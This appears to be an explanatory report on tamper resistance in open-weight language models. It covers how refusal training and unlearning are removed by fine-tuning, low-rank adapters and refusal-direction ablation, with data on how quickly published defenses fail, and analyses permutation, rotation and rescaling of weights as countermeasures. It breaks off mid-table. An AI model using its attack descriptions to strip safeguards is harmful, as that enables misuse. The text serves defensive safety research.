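# Randomizing or obfuscating open model weights to resist safety removal

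## How are safeguards removed from open-weight models, and what could changing the form of the weights do about it?

A language model is a program that predicts text, and nearly everything it has learned sits in its weights: billions of numbers, arranged in matrices, by which the program multiplies its input on the way to an output. Training sets these numbers. The developer feeds the model text, measures how far its predictions miss, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. One such step reads

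$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $L$ for the loss (the error on whatever data the trainer has chosen), $\nabla L$ for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Many companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell black-box access, which lets customers send text and get text back but see nothing else. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) calls such a release one-directional, because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the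 difference with two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outside testers found that an update to the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do that for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

Hosted services also filter a model's inputs and outputs, but someone who runs the model themselves can switch those filters off. That leaves safeguards in the narrow sense, which are properties trained into the weights. These are fragile because the training equation can change any weight, including those that produce refusals. A downloader can change those weights by training the model further with a different $L$, which is called fine-tuning.

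### What developers put into the weights

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, typically by rewarding refusals or by training it to prefer the safe answer in a pair. This training does not remove the model's underlying knowledge, so an attacker only needs to undo the learned refusals.

Unlearning aims to remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model. The developer trains the model to do badly on a hazardous subject while keeping its scores on other subjects. The usual test is WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge without containing it. RepNoise, a method from 2024, pushes the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) on harmful text toward random noise. Circuit breaking turns those activations at right angles to what they were. Such methods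 probably delete little knowledge, since Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading ones.

A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using filters to remove documents that contained listed biology terms. The stronger filter removed about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models kept their unrelated abilities and withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biology text, over ten times more than defenses added after training withstood. However, the models still used the missing information when a prompt supplied it, and no combination of defenses in the study survived fine-tuning followed by such prompts. Filtering also seems to work better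 for removing knowledge than for shaping behavior. According to Casper and colleagues, removing whole scientific domains from the data has given durable results, while filtering for toxicity or for willingness to comply has not.

### How attackers take safeguards out

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and for a large model this needs serious hardware. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is much cheaper. It freezes the original matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added on top:

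$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With $B$ and $A$ only 16 wide, the adapter holds about 131,000, less than 1 percent as many. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that removing safety training already took little money or data with the Llama 2 generation of models. One team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B with adapters for under $200 of computing. Another group, working on safety-trained models generally, needed roughly a hundred examples.

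Attackers can also remove safeguards by editing the weights directly, without any training. Earlier research traced much of a model's refusal behavior to a single direction in its activations, and an attacker who finds that direction can suppress it in the weights. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried this on TAR and SEAM, two defenses built to resist fine-tuning. On one set of harmful requests put to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share that succeeded rose from 2 to 73 percent against SEAM and from 5 to 26 percent against TAR. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's effectiveness, because a request counted as a success if any of 96 variants of the edit worked, but ten well-chosen variants achieved most of the effect. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared four current model families with their predecessors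 and concluded that newer models are not uniformly more resistant to this kind of edit.

Model merging, which adds or averages the weights of several models, can also damage a safeguard. So can pruning (deleting weights), storing the weights at lower precision, and distillation (training a second model to imitate the first). Casper and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested these methods adversarially against defenses designed to resist tampering. This gap matters for some of the schemes below because they try to prevent merging.

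Prompting differs from these other methods because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. In tests by Kuo and colleagues, a simple fixed prompting trick had little effect on the 8-billion-parameter models, moving SEAM from 2 to 6 percent and TAR from 5 to 9 percent. More elaborate prompts may do better. A function-preserving change to the weights does not alter how well any prompt works, because the changed model gives the same answers to the same prompts.

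### How little fine-tuning the defenses withstand

Serious attempts to harden language models against fine-tuning are only a few years old. The best known is TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built by rehearsing the attack during training. At each round the developer simulates a short fine-tuning attack on the current weights, measures how much safety survives it, and adjusts the original weights so that more would survive next time. The objective combines this with a term that preserves ordinary ability:

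$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\mathrm{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model is still safe, and the two $\lambda$ factors weight the terms of the objective. The team tested against up to 26 attacks and reported resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps. Other researchers soon found that changing the random seed, the data or the learning-rate schedule overturned the conclusions for both TAR and RepNoise.

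Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the older defenses through the same test in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They applied each defense to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counted the fine-tuning steps until the model scored above 60 percent on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing gives 25 percent. RMU, ELM and NPO in the table are unlearning methods.

| Defense | Score at start | Steps at rate $10^{-6}$ | at $5\times10^{-6}$ | at $10^{-5}$ | at $3\times10^{-5}$ |
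|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | not within 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | not within 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28% | not within 510 | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| TAR | 29% | not within 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, four of the five defenses appear to work. At ten times that rate, all five fail within 66 steps, compared with 20 for an undefended model. Testing only at the lowest rate would therefore have suggested success, which partly explains why claims in this field have held up poorly. The strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model, which is a different and smaller model, took 510 steps to pass the mark at $10^{-5}$ but only about 126 at the highest rate. Both figures are far below the 10,000 steps in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, but those tests used stricter subsets of the questions, with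 the guessable ones removed, so the results are not quite comparable.

Newer defenses have not done much better. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six of them to four models, then trained the defended models for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples. All 72 defended runs ended more harmful than they began, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. The one real exception was a defense called VAA, which kept Zephyr-7B below 0.07 throughout but had already lowered the model's general ability from 0.66 to 0.43 before any attack. Each run used a single random seed, so it is unclear whether this exception would hold up.

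Casper and colleagues report that the best defense added after training withstood several hundred fine-tuning steps in outside tests, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats that figure. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues found in *TamperBench* (2026) that each of 21 open models was vulnerable to at least one highly effective attack that left its abilities largely intact. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The 10,000-step attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two processors.

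### Where the form of the weights comes in

All the defenses so far change what the model computes. Another approach is possible because many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. For example, a language model's attention layers, which relate each word to the others, multiply the output of a "query" matrix by the output of a "key" matrix, and only the product affects the model's answers. (This "key" has nothing to do with secrecy.) Multiplying the first matrix by a number $\alpha$ and dividing the second by $\alpha$ therefore leaves every answer the same.

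Rescaling changes how the model responds to fine-tuning. Under plain gradient descent, a step on the rescaled model amounts to a step on the original in which the query updates are multiplied by $\alpha^{-2}$ and the key updates by $\alpha^{2}$. With $\alpha = 8$, the query updates shrink 64-fold and the key updates grow 64-fold. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) applied this rescaling to the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. After 293 updates, the filtered model reached 58.5 percent accuracy on the attacker's training questions without rescaling and 69.3 percent with $\alpha = 8$. The unfiltered model reached 68.9 percent without rescaling. Rescaling the unfiltered model with $\alpha = 1/24$ slowed its training, so that it took 225 updates to reach 60 percent instead of 125. The filtered model took 150.

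Rosati and colleagues infer that filtering may add little or no resistance once one accounts for the form of the weights. This seems too strong, because the test covered only 293 updates and three random seeds, and the rescaled filtered model still trailed on questions outside the training set, at 54 percent against 60. But the experiment does show that a change no user could notice in the outputs can nearly halve the speed of an attack or restore it. The weakness of using such a change as a defense is that an attacker can rescale the matrices as easily as a developer can, in one pass and with no data or training.

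### Impossible, or only expensive

Developers might change the form of the weights to make safety removal impossible, or only to make it harder. The first goal looks out of reach for a model that people can freely run and train. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, so a practical defense can only make removal "sufficiently onerous". Any serious claim that removal is impossible therefore has to depend on keeping usable weights from the attacker, for example with a secret key or a chip whose contents its owner cannot read.

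Making safeguards harder to remove is the more modest aim, and it requires a way to measure difficulty. A scheme can demand more computing, data, skill or time, but these are hard to compare. A tenfold increase in computing may stop a hobbyist without hindering a state, while a trick that requires a week of expert mathematics stops nearly everyone until somebody publishes the code. There is also a limit to how much added difficulty can help. Tamirisa and colleagues observe that once removal takes a large fraction of the resources needed to train a comparable model from scratch, the attacker could train one without safeguards instead.

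Making safeguards harder to remove may hinder only the first person who removes them. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and note that a team at the upper end of this range can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for everyone else. Thousands of text models altered this way are already in circulation. If every downloader receives the same file, the work of removal has to be done only once, even if a scheme increases it a hundredfold.

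Whether a scheme works depends on what the attacker knows, so we judge each scheme against three attackers. They differ in what they know about the key, the secret random choices (an ordering, a rotation, a set of scale factors) the developer used to transform the weights.

- The **unaware attacker** downloads the model and runs standard tools on it, without knowing that anyone has transformed the weights. Many published experiments test only this person.
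- The **informed attacker** has read the paper and knows the method but not the key. This attacker designs an adaptive attack, one that works around the defense, and may never need the key if fine-tuning works just as well on the transformed weights.
- The **key-recovering attacker** tries to undo the transformation itself, for instance by comparing the released weights with a public reference model, an unprotected close relative such as the base version.

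In their study of the older defenses, Rosati and colleagues make a similar distinction between a "safety" setting, where the concern is accidental damage, and a "security" setting, where motivated attackers try to break the model. A scheme that stops only attackers who are unaware of it belongs mostly to the safety setting. It may still be worth having, since ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, but its developer should not describe it as protection against misuse.

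The schemes fall into six families. Reordering or rotating the model's internal units produces weights that look different but compute the same function. Rescaling is meant to preserve the outputs while making gradient steps fail, as in SpecDef, a method from Rosati and colleagues. A third family transforms the weights so that merging the model with its relatives, or copying edits from them, produces a broken model. Locking schemes release weights that run properly only with a key, which can be stored in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that even the device's owner can't access. Per-copy randomization gives each downloader a differently transformed version, so that an attack developed on one copy might not work on another. Program obfuscation, a technique from cryptography, is meant to scramble the whole program so that its code reveals little or nothing beyond what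 running it reveals.

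## Does reordering or rotating the weights slow an attacker down?

A developer can shuffle a model's weights, or rotate the axes along which the model stores its intermediate results, without making its answers worse. Both changes take little compute. Whether they hinder an attacker depends mostly on whether the attack relies on particular values being in particular positions.

The design of the transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, determines which changes are available. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 2 7B) and passes this list, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part and a feedforward part, each of which computes something from the list and adds the result back to it.

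The attention part consists of separate heads, each with its own query, key, value and output matrices. A head compares one token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, averages those tokens' values weighted by the comparison, and writes the average back through the output matrix. The feedforward part maps the stream to a larger set of hidden neurons (11,008 in Llama 2 7B), applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and maps the result back to 4,096 numbers.

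### Changes that leave every answer the same

Hidden neurons have no natural order. If a developer moves neuron 7 to position 900 and moves its incoming and outgoing weights along with it, the model adds up the same terms in a different order. In symbols, with $P$ a permutation matrix (a single 1 in each row and column, zeros elsewhere), the developer releases

$$W_{\text{in}}' = P\,W_{\text{in}},\qquad b' = P\,b,\qquad W_{\text{out}}' = W_{\text{out}}P^{\top}.$$

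*Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) points out that every layer can have its own ordering. For one layer of Llama 2 7B, the number of possible orderings has nearly 40,000 digits. Nobody could guess the right one, but that only matters if the attack requires knowing it.

A rotation mixes the hidden neurons instead of reordering them. *GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) shows that in the usual modern feedforward design, a developer cannot fold such a rotation into the matrices before the neurons, because applying the nonlinear function to a mixture differs from mixing the function's results. The developer could leave the rotation in the model as an extra multiplication, which added 3.2 to 5.1 percent to the feedforward block's running time in the paper's tests, but anyone with the released model could read the extra matrix. A secret change inside the feedforward part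 therefore has to be a reordering, perhaps with some rescaling.

Attention allows more. Nothing nonlinear happens between a head's value matrix and its output matrix, so any invertible matrix $R$ cancels:

$$(X W_V R)(R^{-1} W_O) = X W_V W_O .$$

*On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that the attention output stays the same for every such $R$. In many recent models, several query heads share one value matrix, so those heads must also share one $R$, as Bento and Seabra note.

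Queries and keys allow less freedom because they also carry information about position. Most current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that grows with the token's position. A secret rotation works only if applying it before or after the positional rotation gives the same result, which leaves one free angle per pair. A head 128 numbers wide therefore has 64 free angles, compared with 8,128 for an unrestricted rotation. *WUSH-KV* (2026) covers the general case of invertible changes, which can also scale each pair by its own factor. Some models also normalize queries and keys with a learned gain on each coordinate. A secret change must be compatible with that step too, which narrows the options further unless the developer also adjusts the gains.

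*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes how a developer can reorder attention heads without changing the model's output, as long as each head's four matrices move together. But a developer generally can't blend two heads, because each head computes its own attention weights and a blend would need both sets at once.

The most far-reaching change rotates the residual stream. In the method that *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (Jackson, 2023) describes, the developer rotates the list that enters the first layer, undoes the rotation wherever a matrix reads from the stream, and reapplies it wherever a matrix writes to the stream. Between layers, models such as Llama divide the list by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation does not change. They also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, so the developer must first fold those gains into the next matrices. Older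 models also subtract the list's average, which a general rotation changes but a reordering does not.

All the matrices have to share the same rotation of the residual stream. *ARO* (2026) gave each matrix in a random transformer of about a million parameters its own independently drawn reordering or rotation, which broke the model's predictions. A shared rotation works at full scale. *QuaRot*, a technique for storing models at lower precision, rotates Llama 2 70B to spread out a few extremely large activations that make rounding inaccurate. So developers already rotate large models for reasons unrelated to safety.

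### A two-neuron example

Consider a network with one input $x$, two hidden neurons and one output, and leave out the nonlinear function. The hidden neurons compute $a_1x$ and $a_2x$, and the output is $b_1a_1x + b_2a_2x$. With $a = (5, 0)$ and $b = (2, 1)$, an input of 1 gives an output of 10. The rotation

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8\\ 0.8 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

turns $a$ into $(3, 4)$ and $b$ into $(0.4, 2.2)$. The output is still $3 \times 0.4 + 4 \times 2.2 = 10$, although none of the four weights has kept its value.

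Suppose an attacker wants the output to be 9 and trains with half the squared error as the loss. The error is 1, so the gradient for $a$ is simply $b$, and the gradient for $b$ is $a$. One step at a learning rate of 0.01 gives these results:

| Released form | $a$ | $b$ | Output before | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (5, 0) | (2, 1) | 10 | 9.701 |
| Neurons swapped | (0, 5) | (1, 2) | 10 | 9.701 |
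| Rotated | (3, 4) | (0.4, 2.2) | 10 | 9.701 |
| $a$ doubled, $b$ halved | (10, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 10 | 8.989 |

Swapping and rotating do not affect the attacker's progress. Rescaling changes it a lot, and in this case it helps the attacker, who gets slightly past the target in a single step.

### Why plain gradient descent follows the same path

The pattern in the table holds for networks of any size. Let $\theta$ be the original weights and $\theta' = A\theta$ the released ones, where $A$ is an invertible matrix acting on the whole list of weights. Because the change preserves the model's function, the loss satisfies $L(A\theta) = L(\theta)$ for every $\theta$. Differentiating both sides with the chain rule gives $A^{\top}\nabla L(A\theta) = \nabla L(\theta)$, or

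$$\nabla L(\theta') = (A^{-1})^{\top}\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

The attacker takes an ordinary step on the released weights, $\theta'_{t+1} = \theta'_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta'_t)$. To see what this does to the original model, multiply through by $A^{-1}$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,A^{-1}(A^{-1})^{\top}\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

Training the released model is therefore equivalent to training the original with the gradient multiplied by $A^{-1}(A^{-1})^{\top}$. Rosati and colleagues prove this in the same paper as the rescaling experiment described earlier. In the last row of the table, $A^{-1}$ halves $a$ and doubles $b$, so this product multiplies the gradient by 1/4 for $a$ and by 4 for $b$.

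For a rotation, the inverse is the transpose, so the product becomes $A^{\top}A$, which is the identity matrix, and the formula turns back into ordinary gradient descent on the original weights. The inverse of a permutation is also its transpose (both kinds of matrix are called orthogonal), so the same holds for it. The argument applies at every later step too, so an attacker who uses the same data in the same order ends up with a rotated or permuted copy of exactly the model they would have got from the original weights, and it gives the same answers.

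This conclusion still holds with several common additions to gradient descent. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, note that it holds with momentum, where each step carries over part of the previous ones. Bento and Seabra observe that weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, depends only on the sum of their squares, which a rotation does not change. When Maes and colleagues trained GPT-2 by plain gradient descent, performance was identical with and without a random rotation. They saw a slight difference only with a faster attention routine that amplifies rounding errors.

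Rosati and colleagues caution that the identity covers plain gradient descent, and that training only some of the weights needs its own analysis. A low-rank adapter, for example, normally starts with one of its two thin matrices at zero and the other filled with random numbers. If those numbers are drawn from a normal distribution, a rotated random matrix is exactly as likely as the unrotated one. Under plain gradient descent, an attacker who trains adapters on the rotated model therefore does as well, on average, as one who trains them on the original.

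### What changes when the attacker uses Adam

Attackers seldom use plain gradient descent on language models. The standard method is Adam, which gives each weight its own step size:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $m_i$ is a running average of the gradient for weight $i$, $v_i$ is a running average of its square, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight with consistently small gradients still moves at a normal pace. Reordering the weights makes no difference, because each weight keeps its own averages in its new position. Rotating them does make a difference, because it mixes weights with different gradients before Adam computes the averages. Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024) prove both points in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*.

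On its first step, Adam moves every weight that has a nonzero gradient by almost exactly the learning rate, in whichever direction lowers the loss. In the two-neuron example, this takes the output from 10 to 9.920 for both the original and the swapped weights, and to 9.904 for the rotated weights. So the rotation changes the path, but here it speeds the attacker up slightly.

In larger networks, random rotations usually slow Adam down. Xie and colleagues tested Adam on a 1,000-dimensional toy problem whose curvature lined up with the coordinate axes, the most favorable case for Adam. After 100 steps, the remaining loss was 0.00002 without a rotation and 0.00254 with the strongest rotation. When they trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, Adam with rotation was much slower than ordinary Adam. It was also slower than AdaSGD, a simpler method that uses one step size for all parameters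 and so is unaffected by rotation.

Maes and colleagues found that rotating all the weights of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 together made training 16 percent slower. Training was 96 percent slower for a small image-recognition transformer, but rotation had little effect on how fast ResNet-50, an older type of image network, trained.

These figures probably overstate what a developer could achieve, because rotating all the weights together mixes numbers from different layers, and a developer can't do that to a released model that has to remain a working transformer. The team also tried narrower rotations. Mixing only the weights that feed into the same neuron caused no significant slowdown, and GPT-2 even improved slightly. Mixing the weights that leave the same neuron had an effect between that and the full rotation.

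Rotating the residual stream combines these two narrower cases. It mixes weights feeding the same neuron in every matrix that reads from the stream, which did not noticeably slow Adam, and weights leaving the same neuron in every matrix that writes to it. It also mixes the numbers belonging to each token in the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, and Maes and colleagues found no noticeable slowdown from that either. Value matrices were more sensitive than most. For a model like GPT-2, a rotation that preserves the outputs should therefore slow training by less than 16 percent, though nobody seems to have measured this directly.

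Other evidence suggests that the effect nearly disappears over a full training run. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Adam that computes its averages in a fixed, randomly rotated basis, designed to remove the very large activations that make models hard to compress. A GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 22.9 with ordinary Adam and 23.1 with the rotated version. A Llama 2 design of about the same size reached 17.4 with both. The largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, reached 13.4 with ordinary Adam and 13.3 with the rotated version, but that comparison also involved a change to the attention formula.

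All of these experiments trained models from scratch, whereas removing a safeguard usually takes a short run on a finished model, so the percentages may not carry over. If they did, the delay would be trivial. The undefended Llama model in the earlier comparison needed 20 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ to pass the biology mark. A 16 percent slowdown would raise that to about 23 steps, and a 96 percent slowdown to about 39. *RoLoRA* (2024) provides some indirect evidence from fine-tuning. It successfully trained low-rank adapters on rotated Llama models of 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters, and the rotation improved their training at low precision.

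An informed attacker can avoid even a small delay by choosing a different optimizer. Rotation does not affect plain gradient descent, AdaSGD, or Jackson's proposed optimizer, Iso. The attacker can also run Adam in a basis computed from the gradients, without knowing the secret basis. Maes and colleagues computed such a rotation, updated it about every 200 steps, and trained GPT-2 noticeably faster than in the original basis.

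### "Secret Coordinates": hiding where a small edit belongs

Rotation has a better chance against edits that are easy only because they touch a few well-chosen places. Choi's *Secret Coordinates*, a 2026 project report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the fullest argument for using it this way. Choi aims to make editing more work for people without a key than for people who hold one, but does not try to hide what the model computes or to prevent all editing.

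Choi defines this gap through a game. A challenger draws a model and a secret key, applies the function-preserving change that the key selects, and publishes the result with an editing task. An authorized editor can undo the change, make a small edit in the original coordinates, and apply the change again. The adversary has only the published weights. They may use any edit from a stated family $U$, such as one multiplier per neuron, up to a stated budget, and they win if the edited model reaches a score $\tau$ on the task. The measure of protection is the ratio

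$$\frac{\text{lowest cost of reaching } \tau \text{ without the key, using edits from } U}{\text{lowest cost of reaching } \tau \text{ with the key}}.$$

The ratio depends heavily on $U$. For the same release, it can be large against one family of edits and near 1 against another, so a claim of resistance means little unless the developer names the family. Choi's three levels of adversary match the unaware, informed and key-recovering attackers defined earlier.

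The main theorem concerns a network with two linear layers, $f(x) = W_2W_1x$, and $d$ hidden neurons. The developer picks a random rotation $R$ and releases $RW_1$ and $W_2R^{\top}$. The useful edit multiplies each original hidden neuron by its own factor, which changes the function to $W_2(I+D)W_1x$. Here $D$ is zero off its main diagonal, so the edit requires choosing only $d$ numbers. In the released coordinates, the same edit becomes $RDR^{\top}$, which generally has nonzero entries everywhere. An adversary limited to one multiplier per neuron can match only the diagonal of $RDR^{\top}$.

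How much of the edit does the diagonal contain? Choi measures this by the sum of squared entries, written $\|\cdot\|^2$. If the entries of $D$ add up to zero (the edit is "trace-free"), then on average over random rotations

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\text{diagonal of } RDR^{\top}\big\|^2 = \frac{2}{d+2}\,\|D\|^2 .$$

With 4,096 hidden neurons, the adversary's best diagonal edit captures about 0.05 percent of the intended one. With two neurons the average is 50 percent, though individual rotations vary a lot. Take the edit that raises one neuron and lowers the other, $D = \mathrm{diag}(1, -1)$, and the rotation from the example above:

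$$RDR^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.28 & 0.96\\ 0.96 & 0.28\end{pmatrix}.$$

Only about 8 percent of the sum of squares lies on the diagonal, and both diagonal entries have the wrong sign.

The proof takes a few lines. Let $s_1,\dots,s_d$ be the diagonal entries of $D$. The $i$-th diagonal entry of $RDR^{\top}$ is $\sum_a s_a R_{ia}^2$, a weighted average of the original entries. Each row of a random rotation is a random point on a sphere, for which the average of $R_{ia}^4$ is $3/(d(d+2))$ and the average of $R_{ia}^2R_{ib}^2$ is $1/(d(d+2))$ when $a \neq b$. Squaring the weighted average and inserting these values gives

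$$\frac{3}{d(d+2)}\sum_a s_a^2 + \frac{1}{d(d+2)}\sum_{a\neq b} s_as_b .$$

Because the $s_a$ add up to zero, the last sum equals $-\sum_a s_a^2$, so the expression is $2\|D\|^2/(d(d+2))$. Adding up the $d$ diagonal entries gives the theorem.

The trace-free condition is needed because a rotation cannot hide a change that multiplies every neuron by the same factor, since that change looks the same in every basis. That part of an edit doesn't reveal which neurons matter, so leaving it exposed does little to weaken the scheme.

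Two other assumptions matter more. The sum of squares equals the adversary's actual loss only when the hidden activations are uncorrelated and equally large, and when the second layer treats all directions equally. Real language models are far from meeting these conditions. Kaul and colleagues found that a few coordinates of the residual stream have activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Without these assumptions, as Choi shows, the adversary faces a weighted version of the same problem, and the 0.05 percent figure no longer holds.

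The theorem also measures how closely the adversary can imitate one particular edit, but someone removing a safeguard can use any edit that works. They can train a new set of multipliers in the released coordinates, and a different combination may weaken refusals just as well. The game counts any edit that reaches the target score, but the theorem does not rule out success through a different edit.

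Choi then moves from single neurons to blocks, such as attention heads. Suppose the hidden space has dimension $d$ and consists of $H$ equal blocks, and the useful edit works separately within each block. Such edits have $d^2/H$ free parameters, compared with $d^2$ for a full matrix. After thorough random mixing, a block-by-block edit in the released coordinates should therefore capture about $1/H$ of the intended edit, or about 3 percent for 32 blocks. This estimate comes from counting dimensions and is not proven, but it agreed with Choi's tests on randomly drawn rotations.

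The estimate does not apply well to attention heads, because a developer cannot mix real heads without changing the outputs. Choi acknowledges this and recommends rotating within heads and reordering whole heads as safer. But after either change, an edit confined to one head is still confined to one head, perhaps head 19 instead of head 7, and an attacker can look for it by testing the heads one at a time.

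A third variant uses changes other than rotations, which can also slow training itself by distorting the gradients. This variant is a form of rescaling, and the next section examines how well rescaling works. All of Choi's experiments use small linear models. None involves a transformer, a safety-trained model or an attempt to remove a safeguard.

### Which edits get harder, and which do not

Reordering or rotating the weights can obstruct an edit that relies on stored positions, such as a list of neurons to switch off or a set of multipliers prepared for the original model. After a reordering, the list points to the wrong neurons. The attacker can often correct for this by running the released model and measuring which neurons respond, because each neuron behaves as before. A rotation is harder to correct for because it spreads each old coordinate over many new ones, but it can only be applied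 in some parts of the model.

Reordering or rotating the weights would protect unevenly against IA3, a very small adapter that learns one multiplier for each key, value and feedforward coordinate. In the feedforward part, the developer can only reorder and rescale, so every set of multipliers remains available to the attacker in a new order. Values are better protected. With a random rotation inside a head 128 numbers wide, Choi's formula implies that the attacker can still capture on average $2/130$, or about 1.5 percent, of an edit. For keys with rotary positions, the developer can only rotate pairs of coordinates. The average multiplier of each pair then survives, as does half of the difference within it, so the attacker keeps about three quarters of a typical edit. These figures rely on the assumptions of the linear theorem, so they indicate relative strength at best.

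Low-rank adapters escape the obstruction, because changing the basis does not change the rank of an update. Suppose a weight matrix $W$ becomes $W' = SWT^{-1}$ for any invertible $S$ and $T$, and the attacker wants the update $\Delta W = UV^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ have $r$ columns. In the released coordinates this update is

$$S\,(UV^{\top})\,T^{-1} = (SU)\,\big((T^{-1})^{\top}V\big)^{\top},$$

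which is again a product of two matrices with $r$ columns. The rank cannot rise, and since $S$ and $T$ are invertible it cannot fall either. An adapter of the same size can therefore express exactly the same change. In Choi's summary, "secret coordinates break locality, not rank." The simulations agree: adversaries using low-rank updates recovered the hidden edit once they allowed as much rank as the edit itself had.

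Suppose the useful edit changes 16 neurons out of 4,096. Someone with the key needs 16 numbers. Someone without it can use an update of rank 16, which has $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 16 = 131{,}072$ numbers. By Choi's measure the ratio is more than 8,000. But the larger update is only the size of the ordinary adapter worked out in the previous section, which attackers train routinely. The scheme therefore only denies them a much smaller edit that they didn't particularly need.

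Full fine-tuning also gets around a rotation because it can change every weight. By the gradient identity, the rotation does not slow plain gradient descent, and the evidence suggests it delays Adam modestly at most.

Edits based on directions in the activations, such as the refusal direction, are similarly unaffected. Attackers usually estimate such a direction by comparing average activations on different kinds of prompts. If the developer rotates the residual stream by $Q$, the averages rotate with it, so the attacker finds $Qr$ instead of the original direction $r$. Suppressing $Qr$ in the rotated model produces the same answers as suppressing $r$ in the original, because the two edited models differ only by the rotation. The attacker needs neither the key nor any extra computing. However, a copy of $r$ saved from the unrotated model would fail, because it points in the wrong direction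 in the new coordinates.

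## Can the weights be rescaled so that fine-tuning fails?

In the two-neuron example, rescaling was the only change that affected the attacker's progress, and it helped them. A developer would want scale factors so extreme that a training step either does nothing or breaks the model. Researchers have used such factors to make models of 8 and 20 billion parameters break down within about ten steps of fine-tuning. However, an attacker who understands the change can undo it with little effort, and a factor that is too small speeds up safety removal.

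### Curvature and the largest stable step

Consider a network with one input, $x$, and two weights, $a$ and $b$, whose output is $bax$. The input is 1, the attacker wants an output of 2, and the loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(ba-2)^2$. The output is 1 both when $a = b = 1$ and when $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$.

The two versions differ in curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as a weight moves. The curvature is $b^2$ in the direction of $a$ and $a^2$ in the direction of $b$. Both equal 1 in the first version, while in the second they are 0.01 and 100.

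High curvature limits the size of the steps an attacker can take. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, the loss near its lowest point is about $\tfrac12\lambda z^2$, where $z$ is the distance from that point. The gradient is $\lambda z$, so a step of size $\eta$ gives

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\lambda z_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,z_t .$$

The distance shrinks only if $\eta$ is below $2/\lambda$, and a step size of $1/\lambda$ lands exactly on the lowest point. For a curvature of 100, these values are 0.02 and 0.01. One step of plain gradient descent gives the following outputs:

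| Step size | Output from $a = 1$, $b = 1$ | Output from $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
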